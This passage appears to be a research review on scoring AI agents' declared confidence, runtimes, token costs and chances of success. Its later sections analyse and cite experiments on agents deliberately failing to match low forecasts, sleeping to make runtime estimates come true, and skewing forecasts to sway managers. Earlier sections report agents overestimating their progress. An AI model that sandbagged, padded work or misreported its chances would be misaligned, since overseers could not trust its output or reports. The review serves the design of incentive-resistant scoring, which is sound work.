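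Verbal confidence can still be useful for predicting correctness. Its AUROC was as high as 0.77 in Kumaran's tests, though it fell to 0.51 at the lowest.

### Changing confidence from the inside

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects abstention or only correlates with it. They applied activation steering to Gemma 3, which means finding a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes two conditions, then adding or subtracting it while the model runs. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered strongly towards high confidence.

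They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. These shares are less informative than they look. The researchers built the steering pattern from the difference between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, and they used the same difference to measure the shift in confidence. "I abstain" was one of the listed options, so a push that lowers its probability will naturally produce fewer abstentions.

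Kumaran's later steering experiment mostly avoids this circularity. He built the pattern from Gemma 4's activity just after it had answered, before any prompt mentioned abstaining, by contrasting the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence against the 100 with the lowest. He then removed whatever this pattern shared with the one for token probability. Using the remainder to steer the model towards low confidence still made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because Gemma 4 abstained on only 15% of questions to begin with. He didn't repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two patterns were too similar to separate.

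Gemma 4's decision was also largely predictable before it had the option to abstain. A simple classifier trained on its activity just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some of that difference is expected, because the decision comes from the model itself, which ran without randomness, whereas correctness also depends on facts the model may not have.

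Both steering experiments intervened on the model's internal activity, not on the number it declared. They are decent evidence that the internal activity underlying verbal confidence affects abstention, but they don't show that declaring a number makes a model more likely to act on it.

Explicit instructions to abstain affect models unevenly. Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its token-based confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at an instructed threshold of only about 46%. Gemma 3 hardly responded to the same prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Rewording the prompt helped. With 13 of 20 paraphrases, Gemma 3 abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%, and the researchers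 used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate.

### When the choice is already settled

When a model reasons at length, the value of its declaration also depends on when someone asks for it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, move through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They cut its reasoning short at many points and forced it to choose a direction, which showed the move it preferred at each stage.

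The preferred move typically stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the text also named a final choice, it nearly always did so later, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). A plan stated near the end of the reasoning may therefore describe a choice that the model settled much earlier. But the choice was settled only in the sense that it didn't change again without interference. Adding one sentence that endorsed the second-choice move usually switched the preference, and did so in 62.5% of cases even when the model had put at least 95% on its first choice.

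Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings. Its answers were almost as accurate before the preference settled (82.8%) as afterwards (83.0%), so more accurate answers don't explain why the preference settled. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and then walked into it.

Their "belief-action gap" puts a number on this kind of failure. Let V(a) be the value to the model of the position that move a leads to. The gap for a chosen move a is

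max E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)],

where the maximum is over all available moves a′, and E averages over the positions that the model might believe it is in. It is zero if the model picks the best move given its beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. The average fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, although the researchers could read the model's location from its internal activity less accurately after reasoning (13% of the time, down from 35%). The model seems to have acted more consistently without having a sharper picture of where it was.

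This result is suggestive but fragile. Okcu and colleagues had to infer both the beliefs and the values. Their value estimates predicted only 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. They also studied only one small model on one grid.

### Confidence attached to trading orders

Trading offers a less artificial setting, and some newer studies analyse the kind of confidence field that Alpha Arena collected but didn't score. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, ran ten models on a simulation of large Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026, with company names and dates disguised so that the models couldn't rely on remembered prices. The models had to attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to every order. The benchmark used this number only to measure calibration, so models weren't penalised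 for careless figures.

Calibration error ranged from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.43 for Doubao-Seed-2.0, yet the two earned similar returns of 59% and 61%. Qwen3.6-Plus had the third-worst calibration but the highest return, 85%, while Kimi-K2.6 had the fourth-best calibration and lost 24%.

Such large errors are unsurprising given how Zhu and colleagues scored confidence. They computed the Brier score as if confidence were the chance that an order makes money over the next period, which is often close to 50%. The instructions to the models asked for a number between 0 and 1 but didn't say what event it should refer to. Step-3.5-Flash declared 0.85 and 0.82 on two buy orders printed in the paper. If about half of such orders made money, confidence at that level would give a calibration error of roughly 0.35, close to the model's actual error of 0.36. Its declared confidence may have been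 a rating of how attractive each stock looked.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?*, gave the number a consequence. Their models had to split a large order into smaller ones over 10 to 60 minutes. A model scored each of N time slots by how much it wanted to trade then, and declared a single confidence c for the whole plan. Software then set the share traded in each slot to

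(1 − 0.3c) × 1/N + 0.3c × (the share implied by the model's scores).

At zero confidence the software splits the order evenly, and at full confidence it gives the model's plan a weight of 30%. Because the software applies the declared confidence automatically, the model can't fail to act on it.

Higher confidence was associated with better prices, by roughly 0.05% to 0.07% as c rose from 0 to 1, but the regressions explained only 2% to 4% of the variation between runs. Part of this association comes from the formula, which gives more weight to plans declared with higher confidence. If the models' plans help on average, the extra weight will improve the price even when confidence is unrelated to the quality of a particular plan. A cleaner test would give every plan the same weight and check whether the confident ones still did better.

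Shen and colleagues have better evidence that the models' plans were consistent with their confidence. They ran each order eight times and found that a model concentrated its trading in fewer slots on the runs where it declared more confidence. They measured this on the model's own scores, before the software applied c, so the formula can't have produced this pattern.

### Scoring accuracy and consistency separately

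An evaluator can check whether a model acts in line with its stated confidence without knowing any of the right answers. This makes the check easy to run, but it also means that a model can pass with confidence levels that are unrelated to whether its answers are correct. For example, a model could declare 90% confidence on a random half of its questions and 50% on the rest, then answer only the questions it marked 90%. It would be acting consistently with its stated confidence, but that confidence would be useless for finding errors.

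Measuring the accuracy of declared confidence requires a proper score such as the Brier score, ideally split into calibration and discrimination. To check whether a model acts consistently with that confidence, the evaluator must announce a threshold for answering, because withholding an answer at 80% confidence may be sensible when mistakes have serious consequences. The evaluator can then count the answers the model gives below the threshold and those it withholds above it.

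Adding the two results together would hide the problem, and rewarding consistency alone could make it worse, because the easiest way for a model to be consistent is to declare 100% every time and answer everything. Gemma 4 came close to this on MMLU-Pro. On the numeric scale, it declared 100% in 292 of 296 usable ratings, although only 60% of the rated answers were right. It abstained on 6% of the full set of questions.

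The two failures also need different remedies. If a model's confidence is informative but the model doesn't act on it, software can apply the threshold for the model, as Wu and colleagues' software did. If the confidence is uninformative, enforcing the threshold only makes the model act more consistently on a poor estimate.

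## Declared durations, costs and chances of success

People who give an agent a long job usually want to know how long it will take, what it will cost and whether it is likely to work. The agent's answers are forecasts about its own run. An evaluator can score them once the run ends, although the agent could slow down to match its estimate.

A declared chance of success is a probability, so the Brier score applies to it as before. Minutes and dollars need a different rule.

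### Scoring a range

Suppose an agent declares that it is 80% sure a job will take between 10 and 20 minutes, and the job takes 26. Recording a miss isn't enough, because an agent could avoid misses altogether by declaring "between a second and a year". The interval score charges for width as well as for misses. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance from y to the range, if y falls outside it).

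Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so every minute outside the range adds 10 points. The agent scores 10 for the width plus 10 × 6 = 60 for the overrun, a total of 70. An agent that declared 5 to 40 minutes would score 35, all of it for width. If the job had taken 15 minutes, the narrow range would have scored 10 and the wide one would still have scored 35.

The rule is proper. Raising the upper end of the range by a minute always adds 1 point to the penalty, but removes 10 points if the run would have gone past it. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of an overrun is above 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the agent does best by leaving a 10% chance on each side.

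An evaluator can score a range this way only if the agent states how confident it is in the range. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) gives the penalty for a κ% range as 200/(100 − κ) for each unit by which the outcome falls outside it, which is 4 at 50% and 40 at 95%. "Probably 10 to 20 minutes" could mean either confidence level. An evaluator who wants more detail can also ask for several ranges at different levels and combine their scores, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes.

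Because the score is in minutes, one two-day job can outweigh a hundred short ones. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which scores AI systems' forecasts of many different quantities, avoids this by comparing systems within each question and never averaging raw scores across questions. For agent runs, it may be simpler to score the logarithm of the duration. This doesn't change the range an honest model would declare, since a run with a 10% chance of lasting more than 20 minutes also has a 10% chance that the log of its duration exceeds log 20.

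### What a single number means

Users often ask for one number instead of a range. A coding job might take 10 minutes four times out of five, and 60 minutes when the first fix fails. An agent that knew this could honestly answer 10 minutes (the median), 20 minutes (the mean) or 60 minutes (a limit it is at least 90% sure of meeting). A user needs the mean to budget for a hundred such jobs, or the limit to plan around a train departure.

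Each answer goes with its own score. Squared error is lowest on average for a forecaster who reports the mean, and absolute error for one who reports the median. A limit needs the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. If x is the level that the outcome should stay below with probability τ, then

loss = τ × (y − x) when y is above x, and (1 − τ) × (x − y) when y is below it.

For a 90% limit, each minute of overrun adds 0.9 to the pinball loss and each minute of unused allowance adds 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error. The interval score for an 80% range is ten times the sum of the pinball losses at its two ends, with τ = 0.1 for the lower end and τ = 0.9 for the upper. For the range of 10 to 20 minutes, this again gives 10 × (1.6 + 5.4) = 70.

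An evaluator who skips this step can get absurd results. Gneiting (2009) showed this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* by simulating 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and reported the true mean each day. A second always reported 5, and a third always reported 0.05. The third narrowly beat the first forecaster, the expert, on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the expert's absolute percentage error was 18 times as large. The expert lost because the mean did not minimize either measure. Percentage error is especially misleading for durations and costs because it favors low forecasts. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, but one that is too high has no such limit.

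### Agents expect to take longer than they do

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to rebuilding a program from scratch. It tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex; these two programs let the models use tools. Each agent estimated in one session how many minutes a task would take it, then did the task in a fresh session with no time limit. In another experiment, the agents had to keep working on each task for a requested duration, and each task was tested with three different durations.

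| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median runtime with no request | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical miss when forecasting | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Typical miss when given a duration | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Runs within 5% of the requested duration | 4% | 39% | 63% |

(A typical miss of 2× means that the agent was usually out by a factor of about two, in either direction.)

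Of the three models, Fable was the best at forecasting but the worst at working for a requested time, while Astra followed time requests closely. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that these are different skills. When asked to work sixteen times longer on the same task, Astra worked about twelve times longer and Fable only about twice as long. Astra didn't always spend the requested time on new work, however. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read 49 of its on-time runs on tasks that involved tools. In 14 of them, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up, and in another 24 it rechecked earlier work.

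The forecasting prompt asked for a number of minutes without saying whether it should be a mean, a median or a limit. On Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's measure of the typical miss, the median scores best. An agent that gave a limit it was 80% sure of meeting would overestimate four times out of five, about as often as Sol did, so some of Sol's overestimation may be caution. Caution can't account for all the error, though. Sol's forecasts were about three times too high on average, and if its errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, dividing every forecast by three would cut the typical miss only from 3.8× to about 2.5×.

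An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows how an agent can look well calibrated by luck. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast how long they would take to rebuild programs, and both tended to guess about 90 minutes whatever the program. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close.

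The most likely explanation for the overestimates is that models' training data contains a lot about how long work takes people and almost nothing about how fast the models run. Garikaparthi (2026) argues this in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, based on a study of 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was nearly four times, often because they estimated minutes for tasks that took seconds. A model's speed also depends on its hardware, which it can't observe. Two small open models that Garikaparthi ran on his own machines usually underestimated, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

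Agents expect to finish tasks faster than people would, though apparently not by enough. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's preliminary tests, Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself. Even after a run, agents seem to infer its duration from clues instead of sensing it. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could review its finished session, and by a factor of 5.4 when the researchers removed timestamps and similar clues from the record.

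### Agents expect to use fewer tokens than they do

Providers usually charge for each token a model reads (input) or writes (output). In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software bugs, four times each. To get forecasts, they let the same agent explore the code and run tests, but told it to estimate how many tokens a fix would use without attempting one.

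The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output. All eight models underestimated use, most severely for input. Correlation doesn't capture this bias, because forecasts that were always a tenth of actual use would still correlate perfectly with it.

Input is easy to underestimate because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 30 steps involves reading 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens, and a run of 60 steps involves 3.66 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. An agent that adds up the files it expects to open, counting each once, will get a number that is far too low. Bai and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but they ruled out the possibility that a worked example in their prompt, which included its own token count, had lowered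 the estimates. When they removed the example, the two models that could still follow the instructions underestimated by even more.

Better self-knowledge could improve an agent's estimates only so much, since the highest token count among four runs on the same bug was typically twice the lowest. That variation is a good reason to ask for a range. Bai and colleagues asked for exact, unrounded figures, plus a confidence between 0 and 1. Their worked example gives a total of 1,268,500 tokens with a confidence of 0.82. No agent could be 82% sure of using exactly that many tokens, so this confidence, like Claude's 0.72, can't be scored.

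Forecasts can also use a lot of tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the job, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on the forecast as on the job.

Agents asked for a range can still give a poor one. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents declare upper and lower bounds on the budget they still needed at each step. Even after the agents were trained to do this, at most 47% of their ranges contained the actual figure. More capable agents tended to forecast better, but the correlation was only about 0.35.

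### Agents expect to succeed more often than they do

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. They asked other copies of each model to estimate the chance of success. Before the run, the estimating copy could read the code but not execute it. During the run it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In a final version, they told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

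| Average declared chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the run, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

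Gemini's numbers after the run are the most striking, with 77% declared against 22% achieved. The Brier scores show how little use these forecasts were. A forecaster who declared the model's overall success rate every time would have scored 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best that any single prompt achieved, before or after the run, was 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. (The success rates weren't known in advance, but a developer could have estimated them from earlier tasks.)

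Seeing the finished patch didn't detectably improve the models' estimates. The AUROC was slightly higher before the run than after it for all three models (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude), but with only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch makes the model more confident. On one task, the copy that saw only the code gave a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know the right browser setting. The copy that saw the patch gave 82%, and the patch failed. But that effect can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini declared 99% before there was any patch.

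Telling the models to find bugs lowered their estimates, possibly for different reasons in different models. GPT lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked as well. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad patches, which would be a real improvement, but the sample is again too small to be sure.

Overconfidence of this kind affects which jobs an agent takes on. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that every model they tested was overconfident. When failure was costly and the models could turn tasks down, their decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they had declared, but the decisions were bad because those estimates were too high. Showing the models their earlier failures improved both the estimates and the decisions of only some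 models.

### How expectations change during a run

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the models' confidence fell during the run by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed, so the drop is weak evidence that they realised they were in trouble. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded. The prompt for this stage asked about signs of confusion, and half-finished work may look bad to a reviewer, which could also explain the drop. Barkan and colleagues report instead that several leading models became more overconfident as they went on.

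*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked these changes in more detail. Eight models each carried out 100 chores by controlling a character in simulated rooms. One chore was to wash the character's face and then eat bread. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered, for example by making the character drop an object or by ignoring a command. Before starting and at every step, the model listed the requirements it expected to have met by the end. It also gave the probability that this list was exactly right, so its confidence referred to a clearly defined event.

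The models predicted almost complete success at first and lowered their predictions towards the actual result as the run went on. But their estimates of how much they had already done got worse, and late in the run they overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. This is partly because progress is easier to estimate at the start, when nothing has been done.

From one step to the next, the models left 87.5% of their forecasts unchanged, and nine-tenths of those still predicted complete success. Revisions usually made the forecast more accurate, but not when the model had mistaken an irrelevant action for progress. In those cases, predicted completion rose by 31 points on average and accuracy fell by 27. For example, in a task that required bread, one model picked up an eggplant, ate it, and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress.

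Declared confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones better here than in the software study, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87 before the run. The mix of tasks probably explains some of the difference, since it is easier to tell waving a hand from a multi-stage chore than one hard bug from another.

### Why one correction for overconfidence won't do

Agents are too optimistic about their chances of success and their costs, but too pessimistic about their runtimes. A manager who corrects for overconfidence by assuming a lower chance of success, a higher cost and a longer runtime would therefore improve the first two estimates but make the third worse. Both errors can occur in the same run. When GPT-5.5 rebuilt programs for Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, it expected to take four times longer than it did, then overrated its results by about 20 percentage points.

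These errors have different causes. Runtime estimates seem to start from human working speeds, which are slower than an agent's. Token estimates probably leave out the rereading, which has no close equivalent in human work. And an agent judging its chance of success can see why its approach should work, but usually can't see the hidden tests that will determine whether it does.

Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can also depend on the tasks. A model that declares about a 75% chance of success on every task will be overconfident on tasks it usually fails and underconfident on tasks it nearly always completes. SWE-bench Pro is hard, so it leaves a lot of room for overconfidence. On the program-rebuilding tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on average, and its estimates were usually too low, typically by more than 10 points.

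Each model and each kind of declaration therefore needs its own correction. Yang and colleagues did this with a simple formula that rescales declared confidence, and tested it on held-out tasks. For forecasts made before the run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's calibration error fell from 0.55 to 0.13, and the best-calibrated model's fell from 0.14 to 0.08. Like any relabelling, rescaling can't improve discrimination.

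Ranges need a similar adjustment. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a system that forecasts an agent's token use and widens each range by a margin learned from other tasks. It learns a separate margin for each of four points in a run and keeps the lower end of the range from falling below what the agent has already used. These corrections go out of date at different rates. If a provider doubles a model's speed, the correction for runtime may be wrong by a factor of two the same day, even though the agent's token use and failure rate haven't changed.

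## Forecasts that the forecaster can make come true

The proof that honesty earns the best expected Brier score rests on an assumption. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, stated it in an early paper on scoring rules in 1956: neither the forecaster nor the person who commissions the forecast can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote him and then study what happens without it. ("Performative" is the usual term for a forecast that influences its own outcome.)

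Claude's bitcoin forecast met McCarthy's condition. An agent that declares a 30% chance of fixing a bug doesn't meet it, because the agent also decides how hard to try and can make a forecast of 0% come true by not trying.

### Failing on purpose

Suppose an agent has a probability p of finishing a job if it tries. It declares a chance of success, does the work, and earns R points for success minus its Brier loss. If it tries and declares p honestly, it expects

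Rp − p(1 − p),

since p(1 − p) is the expected Brier loss of an honest forecast. If it fails on purpose and declares 0%, it gains nothing and loses nothing, so its total is 0. Trying therefore pays only if

R > 1 − p.

If the reward for success, R, is 1, an agent with any chance of succeeding does better by trying than by failing on purpose. If R is 0.5, an agent with a 40% chance of success expects a reward of 0.20 and a forecast penalty of 0.24 from an honest attempt, for a net score of −0.04. It does better by forecasting failure and then failing on purpose, which scores 0.

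The logarithmic rule is much less forgiving. With R = 1 and p = 0.1, an honest attempt yields

0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.23,

while deliberate failure still yields 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that, at R = 1, failing on purpose wins whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. So an agent that would probably have finished the job can still score better by throwing it away. A larger R helps, but no fixed value is enough for every job. R has to exceed about 3.3 when p is 10% and 5.6 when p is 1%, and it keeps rising as p shrinks.

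Damani and colleagues give a general condition for rewards of this form, which include RLCR's. Let S(p, 1) be the loss after a success and S(p, 0) the loss after a failure, when the agent has honestly declared p. The reward for success must be at least

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)

for every p. An agent that declares 10% and then succeeds has a Brier loss of 0.81, against 0.01 if it fails, and one point for success covers the difference. Under the logarithmic rule the losses are 2.30 and 0.11, and one point doesn't cover it. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic rule it has no upper limit. (The proof assumes an agent that knows its own chances and chooses whatever earns the most on average.)

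Damani and colleagues also used a game to test whether a model would learn this strategy in training. The model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five options and unknown odds, then had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong, and state a confidence of 0. After training with the Brier score, the model predicted 34% of draws correctly. After training with the logarithmic rule, it answered −1 almost every time and had perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

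The same thing didn't happen when they used the logarithmic rule on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% with the Brier score. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on a similar version of HotpotQA with passages removed, and there accuracy fell sharply:

| Training reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
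| Correctness and Brier score, equal weight | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, Brier doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic rule | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The losses were proportionally largest on hard questions, which fits the arithmetic, because an honest attempt is worth least on those questions. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether a model learns to fail depends on its size and the data.

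Some of these failures don't look like sabotage. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, some answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a user may well prefer to a bad guess. Giving up is harder to defend when an agent had a 60% chance of finishing the job.

### Waiting for the estimate to come true

An agent can make a runtime forecast come true by waiting. Suppose an agent is scored on the absolute error of its estimate for the coding job that needs 10 minutes four times out of five and 60 minutes otherwise. An honest agent declares the median, 10 minutes, and is wrong by 10 minutes on average. An agent willing to wait declares 60 minutes and, if it finishes early, sleeps until the hour is up. Its error is always zero, but its average runtime rises from 20 minutes to 60. Asking for a range doesn't help, because the agent can declare "60 to 60 minutes" and get a perfect interval score.

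Agents can already stretch a task to fill a set time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1 to spend 75 seconds on a science question, it had its answer after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed. It was following an instruction, so this isn't evidence that an agent would pad its runtime to improve a score. But an evaluator might struggle to detect padding from the quality of the work, because on nearly two-thirds of tasks the agent's result was equally good at the longest and shortest durations the researchers requested.

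Their forecasting experiment avoided the problem because the session that did the work had no estimate to match. An evaluator who needs one session to both forecast and do the work can deduct points for time taken. If each minute of error loses one point, declaring 60 minutes and waiting saves 10 points on average but adds 40 minutes to the average run. Deducting more than a quarter of a point per minute therefore outweighs the benefit of waiting. A deduction of one point per minute is enough for any job, since a minute of waiting can't reduce the error by more than a minute. With the interval score for an 80% range, the safe deduction is 10 points per minute, because each minute outside the range loses 10 points.

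### When the declaration changes the odds

A declaration can also affect the result without any further action by the agent. For example, a manager might give more computing time to jobs that the agent rates as likely to succeed. Suppose the agent's real chance is 80% when it declares 80%, and each extra point it declares raises the real chance by a quarter of a point. The honest forecast of 80% has an expected Brier loss of 0.160. The agent would get its lowest expected loss, 0.149, by declaring 95%, which is 11 points above the resulting real chance of about 84%.

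*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) defines honesty for such cases. Let f(q) be the probability the forecaster believes the event has once it has declared q. The report is honest if f(q) = q, which makes q a fixed point of f. In the example, only 80% is a fixed point.

They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can favour a dishonest report in this way, even when the influence is mild and there is exactly one honest report. They also show that if the influence varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring report has zero probability of being exactly honest, leaving aside reports at the edge of the scale. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, they prove that the gap between the declared and the real chance is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the example, this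 limit is 0.25 × 0.45, or about 0.11, which equals the actual gap.

For yes-or-no events, an evaluator who knows an upper limit on the strength of the influence can construct a proper scoring rule that brings the best report as close to honest as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential rule, but they prove that any rule with such a guarantee must punish the same misreport unequally at different probabilities, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. To keep the agent in the example within one percentage point of the truth, an exponential rule has to punish a small misreport near 90% about 22,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. A model trained with such a rule might learn very little about jobs with even odds.

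Even this fix fails when there are three possible outcomes, such as finished, partly finished and failed. If the evaluator knows only a limit on the influence, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the strength of the influence.

An honest forecast may also be harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. The Brier score ranks 10% and 90% equally, though most people would much prefer a 10% chance of a run.

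Audits can reduce a forecaster's exaggeration but may not eliminate it. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, assumes that an auditor is more likely to catch a larger misreport and fines the forecaster when it does. He proves that if the real chance drifts towards the forecast, then under a strictly proper rule no fine is large enough to make the true probability the best report, unless that probability is 0, 50% or 100%. Close to the truth, the benefit of exaggerating grows in proportion to the exaggeration, while the expected fine grows with its square, so the benefit of a small enough exaggeration always exceeds the expected fine. In the manager example, an expected fine of 2d² for a misreport of size d lowers the best report from 95% to 83%. A fine of 7d² lowers it to 81%, but no fine lowers it to exactly 80%.

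Chan's solution is to pay a flat fee for the forecast and keep the audits, so that the forecaster can influence only the expected fine. This requires an auditor who can tell what the true probability was. That is often impossible with human experts, but an evaluator of software agents could estimate the probability by giving the same job to many fresh copies of the agent that haven't seen the forecast.

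The developer can also change how the forecaster learns, by fitting each round of forecasts to the results that followed the previous round and treating those results as fixed. In the example, a model that began at 95% would move to 84%, then 81%, then 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures like this settle on honest reports under suitable conditions. Reinforcement learning that rewards the forecast and the work together offers no such protection, because it also reinforces any conduct that makes the forecast come true.

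### Forecasts conditional on an action

Sometimes a forecaster cannot honestly give any single forecast, because announcing it would make it wrong. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials respond to a forecast of many Covid-19 cases by imposing social distancing, which prevents the cases, and to a forecast of few cases by doing nothing, which lets the virus spread. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the officials do.

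Boeken and colleagues work out when a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist. When the evaluator knows only which things can affect which, not how, the guarantee requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the action named in the condition, and that no hidden factor affect both the action and the outcome.

Even so, the agent may not have a reason to report it. Suppose method A fixes a certain bug 50% of the time and method B 25% of the time, and a manager uses whichever method the agent rates higher. If the agent is honest, the manager picks A, and the agent's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it declares 20% for A and 25% for B, the manager picks B, and the loss falls to 0.19. The forecast for B was accurate, and nobody ever tests the lie about A. (Boeken and colleagues adapt these numbers from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm.)

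If the evaluator doesn't know how forecasts influence the choice of action, an ordinary scoring rule can provably favour a false forecast, even for the action that someone goes on to take.

The problem is easier if the manager always picks the highest-rated method. The evaluator can then reward the agent for the manager's result and add a small proper score, worth less than the smallest difference in expected results between any two methods. Here the difference is 0.25, so a score worth up to 0.2 points is safe. With the Brier score reversed so that 1 is best, an honest agent averages 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, and an agent that tells the lie averages 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 ≈ 0.41.

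The manager could also choose at random some of the time, so that every method has a known chance of being tried. Dividing each score by that chance restores the incentive to be honest about every method, though the manager sometimes has to use the worse one.

### Designing the score and the job

The simplest safeguard is to make success worth more than the forecast score, preferably by a wide margin. For the Brier score, R = 1 is only just enough. An honest attempt is then worth p², so a job with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.01 points. If the developer also deducts 0.05 points for computing time, the agent does better by failing at once, although the attempt would have been worth making without the forecast score. Raising R to 3 makes the same attempt worth 0.21 points before the deduction. For the logarithmic rule, Tan and colleagues cut the weight of the forecast score to about 0.19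 and saw no sign of deliberate failure. That weight satisfies the condition for any chance of success above about 0.5%, and they suggest barring more extreme confidence levels to deal with the rest.

An evaluator who can repeat a job can stop rewarding certainty altogether. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an estimate of the gap between the declared and the real chance. If the agent declares q and succeeds in a share s of n independent runs, the penalty is

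(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for luck. An honest agent's penalty averages zero whether its chance of success is 10% or 90%, so trying is worthwhile for any positive R. The drawback is that each job needs at least two runs, and in practice many more, because the penalty is very noisy with few runs.

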